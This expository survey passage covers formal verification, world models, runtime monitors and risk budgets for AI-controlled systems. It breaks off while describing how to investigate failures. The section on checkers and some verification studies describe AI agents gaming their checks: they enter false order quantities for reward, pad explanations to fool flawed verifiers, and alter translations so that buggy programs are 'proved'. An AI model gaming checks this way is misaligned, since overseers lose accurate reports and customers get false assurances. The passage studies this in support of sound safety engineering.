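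In one example, a program loops *m* times, each time adding 1 to a number *a* or subtracting 1 from it. The goal is to prove that *a* ends up between −*m* and *m*. A counter *j* starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each pass, and the loop stops when *j* exceeds *m*. The language model proposed a correct limit on *a* in terms of *j*, but the proof failed because the model omitted the fact that *j* never exceeds *m* + 1.

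LORIS then asked the model to explain its reasoning, and a model translated each step into logic. One step was "j > m, therefore j = m + 1". A solver found this step invalid because the stated facts also allowed j = m + 2. LORIS reported the faulty step to the model, which added the missing limit, and the proof succeeded.

In LORIS, if the translation of a reasoning step is wrong, the model gets misleading feedback and may waste a round. The error cannot cause a false proof, because Frama-C, an established verifier, always checks the proposed invariant against the original program and goal. LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in its main test.

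The risk is much greater when a model translates the goal or the program. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) studied 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones. Dafny cannot verify Python directly, so an AI agent had to translate each program and its specification before proving anything. When one agent did all of this freely, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. Dafny accepted the proofs, but the statements it checked no longer represented the original programs and requirements, so a successful proof was not evidence that the Python code worked.

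Lahiri then split the work into stages. The agent translated without seeing the goal of the proof, and software safeguards stopped it from changing the translation to make the proof easier. The system could also prove a program wrong by finding an input on which the program failed. It reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of its verdicts were right. The remaining ten or so were wrong despite their machine-checked evidence, mostly because of incorrect preconditions, the assumptions about a program's inputs. By comparison, a language model that simply judged every program was right 72% of the time.

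Engineers can assess a system of this kind by looking at what its last check tests the result against. Earlier translation errors cause only delays if the check uses the original requirement, but if it uses a translation, everyone has to trust that translation too. For instance, VAL checks a travel plan only against a model's PDDL translation of the customer's request.

How often a translation happens also affects whether people can review it. The retailer translates its refund policy once, so a lawyer and an engineer can spend a week reviewing the translation. But each of the 1,000 daily requests needs a new translation, and nobody can review them all. If 5% of those were wrong, the system would give 50 customers a day a valid proof about something they did not ask for.

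### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs limited what engineers could verify. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, put verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by security testers. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites HACMS as evidence that verification can work in practice, but adds that the effort required has historically grown too fast as systems get larger.

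AI has sharply reduced the effort needed to write formal proofs. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In October, Axiom Math finished a larger project, a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that the project also uncovered a problem in one published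 argument, which the Lean proof avoids by taking a different route.

Readers can trust the Fermat proof without reading its 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. A separate program confirmed that this line matches the statement in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. The agents wrote the intermediate theorems and usually checked that each one was true before trying to prove it, which saved time by catching several false ones early. The final result did not depend on these checks. Lean checked every step up to the original goal, so a badly worded intermediate theorem could only have been useless.

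The statement of Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to check because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Checking the statement of the classification also requires checking the Lean definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. The refund rule is short, but each of its terms needs a definition too. "Amount paid" might include delivery, a gift card or a later price adjustment, and "within 30 days" might start at the order, the dispatch or the delivery. The retailer has no library of agreed definitions to compare with its own.

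Making proofs easier to find therefore leaves people with the work that is hardest to automate. Ammann writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as verification scales up. She proposes tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions instead of long proofs.

It also removes a useful warning. When an engineer fails to prove a program correct after days of trying, she starts to suspect that the program or the specification is wrong. An agent that is allowed to adjust the assumptions can keep going until it can prove some version of the statement, as Lahiri's experiment with buggy programs shows. A simple precaution is to finalize the specification before the search begins and not let the agent edit it, as Mei and Douglas do with their theorem statements.

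### World models in Guaranteed Safe AI

A specification about physical events also needs a correct description of how those events happen. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls this description the world model and makes it one of the three components of Guaranteed Safe AI, along with the specification and the verifier. The AI system itself can remain opaque while the verifier provides evidence that it is safe. This evidence can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation.

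"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. At level 1, the model is a neural network trained to simulate the surroundings, like the network that renders images for the braking car. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects. At level 4, somebody has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The refund cap comes close to level 5, because the gate refuses a call for $600 whatever is happening outside.

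Many systems have to deal with people, whose behaviour nobody can predict accurately with a readable model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything that people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to cover all of it. This is sound, but it can make the system very cautious. Suppose the braking car, which slows at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay, passes a row of parked vans. The world model allows a pedestrian to step out 5 metres ahead at any moment. To stop in time at speed v, the car needs

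0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 5

so it may drive at no more than 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. If the model allows a pedestrian to appear immediately in front of the car, no speed is safe. The designers have to exclude some behaviour to make the car useful, and the guarantee does not cover what they exclude.

A world model can also be wrong in ways that nobody has listed. If the chance of this is at most ε per step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, Dalrymple and colleagues put the probability of real safety at no less than

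(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. For a 99% probability of safety over that hour, ε must be below about one in 3.6 million. If errors occur independently at a constant rate, the rule of three implies that developers need about 300 hours of driving in which the world model never fails.

That is at least as much driving as the developers would need without any proof, since 300 separate one-hour drives without an accident would also support a 99% safety rate. As with the refund gate, the proof helps when they replace the learned controller, because evidence about the road, the brakes and the tyres remains valid unless the new controller takes the car into untested conditions.

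### Whether good enough world models are possible

Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the most serious risks. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, engineers could rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that we still don't know what much of our genetic material does.

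Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a weaker model leads to a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. For example, a model can correctly specify that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. This reply works when a loose limit is still useful, as in the crosswind proof, which needs only a limit on how fast the wind changes. For a newly designed molecule, however, a justified limit on the harm it might do could be so wide that the verifier would have to reject every molecule.

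They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models can exist. But an attacker only needs to predict the result of one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. The AI's world model could also be stored in a network that nobody can audit.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing does rely on assumptions, but road tests also expose a car to causes of accidents that nobody has modelled, such as the Waymo taxi's lost wheel. That is a reason to use evidence from both road tests and world models.

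Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports guarantees where engineers already have a good theory, as they do for loads on steel. It offers less support in biology or psychology, where critics complain that such a theory is missing.

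Runtime monitoring can detect some errors in a world model. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees. According to the model, its distance from the centreline should change by 5 × sin 10° ≈ 0.87 metres in a second, give or take 0.3 metres for wind and uneven ground. If satellite positions show a change of 2 metres, the model is missing something, perhaps ice. The monitor can switch to the fallback controller, but the proof that the fallback can stop the aircraft in time probably relies on the same model of the tyres. Designers therefore need a fallback whose proof allows for worse conditions than the main controller's proof does.

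### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, engineers must still decide which outcomes to forbid. For a robot arm or an aircraft, they routinely specify a region that the machine must not enter. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm can depend on the customer's health, her savings and what she does next. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore concede that the specification would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would avoid the need for such a model, but someone would then have to verify what the chatbot believes.

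One of their suggestions is to write the specification in logic and use neural networks to recognise the concepts it mentions, such as "injury". This allows the specification to express more requirements, but it brings back the problem of the car that reports pedestrians as red lights.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also proposes limiting each specification to a particular task, which is far more practical. Neither the refund cap nor a limit on drug concentration requires a definition of harm. But the paper's argument for urgency concerns powerful, general-purpose AI systems, and a collection of narrow specifications covers only the harms that somebody thought to include.

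Even a narrow specification may involve a choice that engineers should not make alone, such as how much risk of an overdose is acceptable in return for treating more infections. Dalrymple and colleagues think such limits should ideally come from collective deliberation. Ammann lists methods for this among the open problems, including ways to combine the views of groups that disagree about risk.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

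The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The original plan was to build tools for modelling and verification, train AI systems to use them, and show that the results worked in industry. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a specification and a world model.

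By April 2025, nine research teams had funding to develop quantitative guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes one project that uses probabilistic models and PRISM, an established model checker, to evaluate AI systems that automate business processes.

The plan then changed twice. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped the work on training specialised AI systems because general-purpose models were improving so fast that it expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities without the programme's help. It moved the £18 million intended for this work to the tools. Later, ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the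 original plan had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, but it had since become so. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use equally capable models without one. Ammann, who took over as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

Since May 2026, the programme has concentrated on tools that let many AI agents produce verified software and models, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA has given £22 million to eight projects, whose targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Cybersecurity is a much easier setting for a world model because programming languages and processors have precise rules, although attackers can exploit physical effects that those rules leave out. People still have to specify what "secure" means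 for each system.

Demonstrations outside software are at an earlier stage. ARIA highlights a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. The team is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. The first-round industrial projects will run to their planned end, and a few may receive extensions.

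Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a smaller demonstration, which he calls a toy example. An automated method extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote it as a Python program. Tegmark's team then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. If developers run the extracted program in place of the network, they no longer have to trust an opaque component. However, few tasks have a specification as clear as that of addition.

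Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. Ammann leaves open how quickly its methods can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering, and whether progress will justify another round of funding for applications before then.

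## Allocating verification effort between the parts

A safety argument for the braking car can fail because of the specification, world model, distance sensor, learned controller or monitor, and no developer has the resources to check all of these as thoroughly as possible. To decide which parts to spend the next month checking, developers have to estimate how much each one contributes to the system's overall risk.

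### A complex channel beside a simple one

Assessors faced a similar problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in the UK. The reactor has two systems that can each shut it down alone. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the system was allowed to fail in at most one of every 1,000 events that require a shutdown. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler.

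Two systems that each fail on one demand in 1,000 can't be assumed to fail together on only one in a million. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that some demands are harder than others. When one system fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other system is more likely to fail too.

They found a simple product that does hold when the second system, or channel, is so simple that it may have no faults at all. They call a channel perfect if it would never have a critical failure, however long it operated. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Then

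P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

A perfect B never fails, so both channels can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B has a fault is settled before a demand arrives, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on that demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B has a fault, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

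The result depends on several conditions:

- Channel B can make the system safe by itself.
- "Perfect" refers to failures in the real world. A proof that B meets its specification is good evidence of perfection, but the specification may be wrong.
- The channels share nothing that could disable both.
- The two probabilities are known. In practice, assessors estimate them, and their doubts may be connected. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too.

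Littlewood and Rushby add a term C to cover shared faults and connected doubts. C is the probability that something common to both channels defeats them, and the bound becomes C + pA × pB. With C = 10⁻⁵, pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. UK assessors commonly reject claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because some doubt about the requirements always remains. Below that level, improving either channel no longer strengthens the claim. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the analysis to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

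For a controller that runs continuously beside a monitor, as in the Simplex architecture, the formula is almost the same. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P, where F is the controller's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the failure rate of anything the controller and monitor share.

An incident in February 2005 shows how a shared fault can arise in the requirements. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps gave the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. A single mistaken assumption about when a fuel computer counts as healthy disabled both the pumps and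 the warning. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties from the system's safety case, such as how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, instead of the detailed requirements of one component.

A monitor can also cause harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. A monitor had classified roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count false alarms separately, each multiplied by the harm it would cause. Where a false alarm is dangerous, a monitor that misses fewer failures but intervenes more often may increase the total risk.

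### When both parts share a sensor

Suppose the braking car's learned controller and its monitor use the same distance sensor. The numbers that follow are illustrative. When an obstacle appears, the sensor reports a dangerously wrong distance with probability s = 10⁻⁴, and the controller makes a dangerous error with probability c = 10⁻². The probability that the monitor has a fault which would let such an error through is m = 10⁻³. A wrong distance defeats both parts, so

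risk ≈ s + c × m = 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

The sensor accounts for about 91% of this. The table compares several ways to reduce it.

| Change | Risk removed | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor ten times better | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Controller ten times better | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Perfect monitor | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Sensor failures halved | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Second, equally reliable sensor for the monitor | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

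The last row assumes that one sensor failure in ten has a cause, such as thick fog, that affects both sensors. These shared failures contribute 10⁻⁵. The controller and the monitor can also both fail independently, each through its own fault or its own sensor, which adds about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If every sensor failure affected both sensors, adding the second sensor would have no benefit.

Developers should choose the change that removes the most risk per dollar. Halving the sensor's failures removes about 5.6 times as much risk as making the monitor ten times better, so it is the better investment unless it costs more than 5.6 times as much. If the monitor work costs $100,000 and the sensor work $300,000, the sensor work removes almost twice as much risk per dollar.

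The best choice changes as the system improves, so developers need to repeat the calculation after each step. Once the sensor's failure probability falls to 10⁻⁵, the sensor adds no more risk than the controller and monitor together. From then on, making the monitor ten times better removes more risk than halving the sensor's failures.

A tenfold reduction in failure rate has the same effect in the controller as in the monitor, because only the product of their failure rates matters. Improving the monitor often takes less work. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the controller fails on at most one obstacle in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and developers have to repeat the tests after retraining. Engineers can prove a simple monitor correct once, and the proof still holds after the controller is retrained.

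### When retraining changes what a monitor catches

Many monitors have known gaps, which makes the probability that they are imperfect 1. Littlewood and Rushby's bound then gives them no credit at all. Developers of such monitors usually measure coverage instead, the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor prevents an accident. The car's crash rate is then

crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

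Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether coverage can be measured once and reused for every later version of the controller. They saved a neural driving controller at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 simulated scenarios, which combined 150 routes with different traffic and random events. A monitor with its own LiDAR triggered emergency braking. They first recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed it to see whether the monitor would have prevented any crash. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

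| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The extra training made the controller safer but the guarded car slightly more dangerous. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor could handle, so the monitor could correct a smaller share of its remaining errors. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the guarded car had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Reusing the second version's coverage would have given a prediction of 0.107.

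The simulated car crashed far more often than any real car, and Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect exists, without estimating how common it is. The monitor could intervene only in the last two seconds before a crash, so the experiment excludes accidents that false alarms might cause. The researchers conclude that developers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes suitable measures for such tests: how much safety a monitor adds to a particular network, how much hazard remains, and how much the monitor reduces availability.

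Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids the problem because it assumes that an imperfect monitor catches nothing. Retraining does not affect a monitor without gaps, such as a correct refund gate. This is a reason to spend verification effort on making a small monitor complete for one property before adding partial checks for many others.

### Controllers that come to rely on a guard

Developers can also change the controller's errors by training it with the guard switched on. This prevents accidents during training, but the controller may never learn to be safe by itself. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), robots trained behind a barrier filter with a standard learning algorithm collided in 98% of episodes when the researchers removed the filter.

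When the learned controller proposes driving into another robot during training, the safety filter substitutes a safe command, and the controller receives the reward for that command. The learning algorithm can therefore overvalue dangerous proposals. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape from one.

Their remedy is to have the controller learn only from commands that the robots actually executed, and also learn to imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions, which the robots never have to enter. Without the filter, controllers that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. By the rule of three, this supports a collision rate below about 0.17% in similar episodes. Controllers that received the positions of everything in the scene collided in 7–8% of episodes in the most crowded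 setting.

Such dependence does not always develop. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using several kinds of guard and ten random seeds. They then tested each controller with and without its guard. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of guard.

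| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Whether a controller became dependent on the guard varied with the random seed. Hamilton and colleagues found dependence less likely when the controller lost reward each time the guard intervened, although the two-dimensional results show that this penalty doesn't always prevent it. Training without a guard, but with a penalty for breaking the safety rules, most consistently produced controllers that were among the best. That method is suitable only in simulation, where accidents do no harm.

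A controller that has come to depend on a safety filter during training no longer provides a second layer of protection. In the illustrative car, if dependence raised the controller's error probability from 1% to 98%, the total risk would rise from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.1 × 10⁻³, because almost every fault in the monitor would cause an accident. Some researchers see no problem with this dependence as long as the filter stays on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explicitly assumes that it will, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. Developers who want to count both layers in a safety argument, however, have to test the controller with the filter off.

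### Models that learn a checker's gaps

Language models can adapt to a checker more directly, because developers often use its verdicts as the reward in training. Suppose the retailer rewards its agent whenever the gateway accepts a call and the customer is satisfied. A model that writes "60 items" for an order of 40 gets the customer a bulk discount and earns the reward. Training then makes such false entries more likely, and each one is a leak. Researchers call this reward hacking.

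A verifier's accuracy is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can compute that quality exactly. Readable rules allow or block an agent's action based on ten facts, such as the tool and the user's role, and a model with 4 billion parameters has to name the facts that determined the decision. There are only 124,416 combinations of facts, so the program can work out which facts mattered in each case.

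The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against several deliberately flawed checkers, while an exact checker scored the same answers without influencing training. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start.

| What the training checker rewarded | Score from that checker at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right facts | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Facts sufficient to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
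| All relevant facts, with no penalty for others | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the second checker, the model learned to pad its answers, in one case listing eight facts when only three mattered. The training would have looked successful from that checker's scores alone. With the last checker, the model soon got full marks for almost every answer, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

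Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this before training by giving each checker pairs of explanations and counting how often it preferred the worse one. The checker that rewarded sufficient facts preferred the worse one 21% of the time, and the checker that ignored reasons did no better than chance. It also matters whether a checker errs towards generosity, because a model can exploit undeserved rewards. The damage from the checker that ignored reasons recurred in all ten replication runs and was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied. The experiments cover only small models and one kind of task.

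How systematic a checker's errors are matters as well as how many it makes. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training often works despite random errors, but a systematic error becomes dangerous once the model can find the input that triggers it. Even a deterministic logic checker's scores diverged from the true ones after about 250 steps. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held the rate of wrongly accepted answers constant and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Models exploited the error more when more questions shared it, since the same answer then earned rewards on all of them.

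A readable checker has some advantage here. In mathematics training, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker stayed stable while models exploited a fine-tuned neural one, sometimes by answering with a single bracket or a long string of nonsense. But learned checkers vary. A language-model judge did no harm in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a stronger judge delayed the exploitation. The model's score from an independent panel peaked at step 200 with a weak judge but was still rising at the end of training with a stronger one.

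For robots, *No Free Checker* (2026) recommends scoring the trained system with checkers that were not used to train it. The retailer could similarly compare a sample of accepted discounts with the order database and keep those results out of the reward. Some of the verification effort therefore has to go to a second checker, even if the first one is good.

### Restricting the network or improving it

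One way to allocate verification effort is to trust the learned part as little as possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) develop this approach as the "dependability perspective" in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. They argue that nobody can strongly assure a large network by analysing or testing it, so engineers should focus on guards they can build and check by conventional methods. However, a guard that relies on the network's perception of the road inherits the network's errors. The simplest alternative is automatic emergency braking, which uses a basic sensor such as radar and a model of how the car moves. Engineers can assure it for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

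Such a guard may brake hard when a gentle lane change would have sufficed, which can cause a collision from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest an intermediate safety system with its own, simpler learned model. If the main network classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box that the car can drive over, the intermediate system might treat it as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early. Nobody has to prove the intermediate system safe, because its job is to make emergency braking rarer. It does need to make different mistakes from the main network, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the benefit of this diversity is hard to demonstrate in any particular case.

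The other policy is to improve the network where its errors do the most harm. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz et al., 2022) starts from the fact that equally large errors can have very different consequences. If a pendulum is leaning to the right, the controller still pushes it back when the network overestimates the angle, but does nothing when the network estimates that the pendulum is upright.

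They calculate a risk ρ(s, ε) for making error ε in state s, by simulating what the controller would do next and giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. Training then minimises

ordinary error + λ × ρ(s, ε)

where λ sets the importance of risk. They also collect more training images in states where an error would add the most risk. This excludes states in which the pendulum will fall whatever the network reports, since better perception cannot help there.

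In simulation, the new training objective kept the pendulum upright for an average of 492 steps out of a maximum of 500, up from 234. With only 50 training examples, choosing them by risk raised the average from 152 steps to the full 500. For a camera system that helps aircraft avoid each other, the method reduced collision risk by up to 37%. The calculation requires a controller and a model of the system's motion, so its results, like a monitor's, depend on a correct world model.

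For a precise requirement such as a speed limit, a complete guard can remove nearly all the risk, far more than a 37% reduction, so restricting the network is clearly the better policy. But a guard can't correct a wrong distance if it relies on the same measurement. If the example car's distance came from a camera network, and risk-driven training cut that network's dangerous errors by 37%, the total risk would fall by 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, about four times the reduction from making the monitor ten times better.

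A safety filter with accurate information can still leave a weak controller unsafe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that used an exact simulator to look ahead and correct robots controlled by learned models. The filter increased the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of model and benchmark, but in one combination the share reached only 63.4%, up from 40.4%.

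Developers could also combine the two policies by including the monitor when they simulate the consequences of each perception error, so that training concentrates on errors the monitor would miss. This might prevent the loss that Terrosi and colleagues observed when training mostly removed errors that the monitor already handled. It would also make the network depend more on that monitor, so developers would have to repeat the training if they changed the monitor.

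### Risk budgets

To know when to stop improving a system, developers need a risk budget, an acceptable failure rate that they divide among its parts. For catastrophic failures in aircraft, the usual limit is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Littlewood and Rushby explain where this number comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, there are 100 such failures in total, and at 10⁻⁹ per hour, each has a 1% chance of occurring during the fleet's lifetime.

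Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing alone, because by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without a failure, 300 times the fleet's lifetime. Dividing the budget between a controller and a monitor makes part of the task feasible. Suppose developers reserve half the budget, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, for faults that affect both parts, and the other half for separate faults. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, carefully verified channel. The table shows what each probability would require of the learned controller.

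| Probability that the monitor is imperfect | Permitted controller failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 million |
| 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 600,000 |

The fleet of 100 aircraft could fly 600,000 hours in two years, but the count restarts whenever developers retrain the controller. No test could confirm the half of the budget reserved for shared faults, so engineers have to rely on different kinds of sensors and a careful search for common causes.

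Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to control risk without specifying how much is acceptable. They propose that a public authority set a maximum failure probability and a range of operating conditions for each use. Developers would then test their network statistically, without needing access to its weights. Their proposal separates the political decision about acceptable harm from the technical question of whether a product meets the limit.

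RoMA makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often the network's answer becomes wrong. On small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact calculation is possible, its estimates were within 1% of the true probability. It assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, at least after a mathematical transformation, which is not always true. It also excludes deliberate attacks. Even with an accurate estimate, developers would still need to work out how the network's errors combine with those of the sensor and the monitor to know how often a car would crash.

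### Standards for cars and aircraft

Aviation rules already let engineers divide the required rigour between two parts. The guideline ARP4754 assigns each function an assurance level based on the possible consequences of its failure, with Level A the most demanding, and DO-178 describes how to develop software to that level. Littlewood and Rushby report that a Level A system can consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. Their formula supports this rule, provided that the monitor checks the right property and the parts share little.

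Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record is impressive, but it covers only failures of the software itself. A mistake in the requirements can also endanger an aircraft, as happened with the empty tanks on the A340.

For cars, ISO 26262 has a similar rule called ASIL decomposition. An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D determines how rigorously engineers must develop a part, with D the strictest. Parts marked QM need only ordinary quality management. Engineers can replace one ASIL D requirement with two redundant requirements: one at C and one at A, both at B, or one at D and one at QM. With the last option, engineers would put most of the effort into a monitor at level D and leave the learned controller at QM.

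The standard permits this only if each part can meet the original safety requirement alone and the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to show that no single fault can disable both and a fault in one cannot spread to the other. The example car fails this test because its controller and monitor share a distance sensor. Its designers would have to develop the sensor to ASIL D or give the monitor another source of information.

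*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) compares several ways to fit learned components into ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It classifies a separate monitor as a way to assure the whole system, but redundant learned components only as a way to make the output more reliable. Redundant networks trained on similar images may well miss the same pedestrian.

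Newer standards address learned components and runtime guards more directly. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a camera network that works as designed but does not recognise an unusual vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles. For aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes how to limit the behaviour of a complex function with runtime assurance, the approach behind Simplex. The European standards body EUROCAE also has a working group, coordinated with the EU's aviation safety agency, on certifying neural networks for safety-critical use in aircraft.

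## Finding which part caused a failure

A monitor is there to catch the learned controller's mistakes, so when a monitored car crashes, at least two things have usually gone wrong. Investigators then have to work out which of them caused the crash and which repair would have prevented it. They can do this in three steps:

1. Preserve the data that passed between the parts, with timestamps, as well as the raw sensor data and the exact software versions.
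2. Compare each part's recorded inputs and outputs with its contract.
3. Rerun the case with one part corrected, and see whether the crash still happens.

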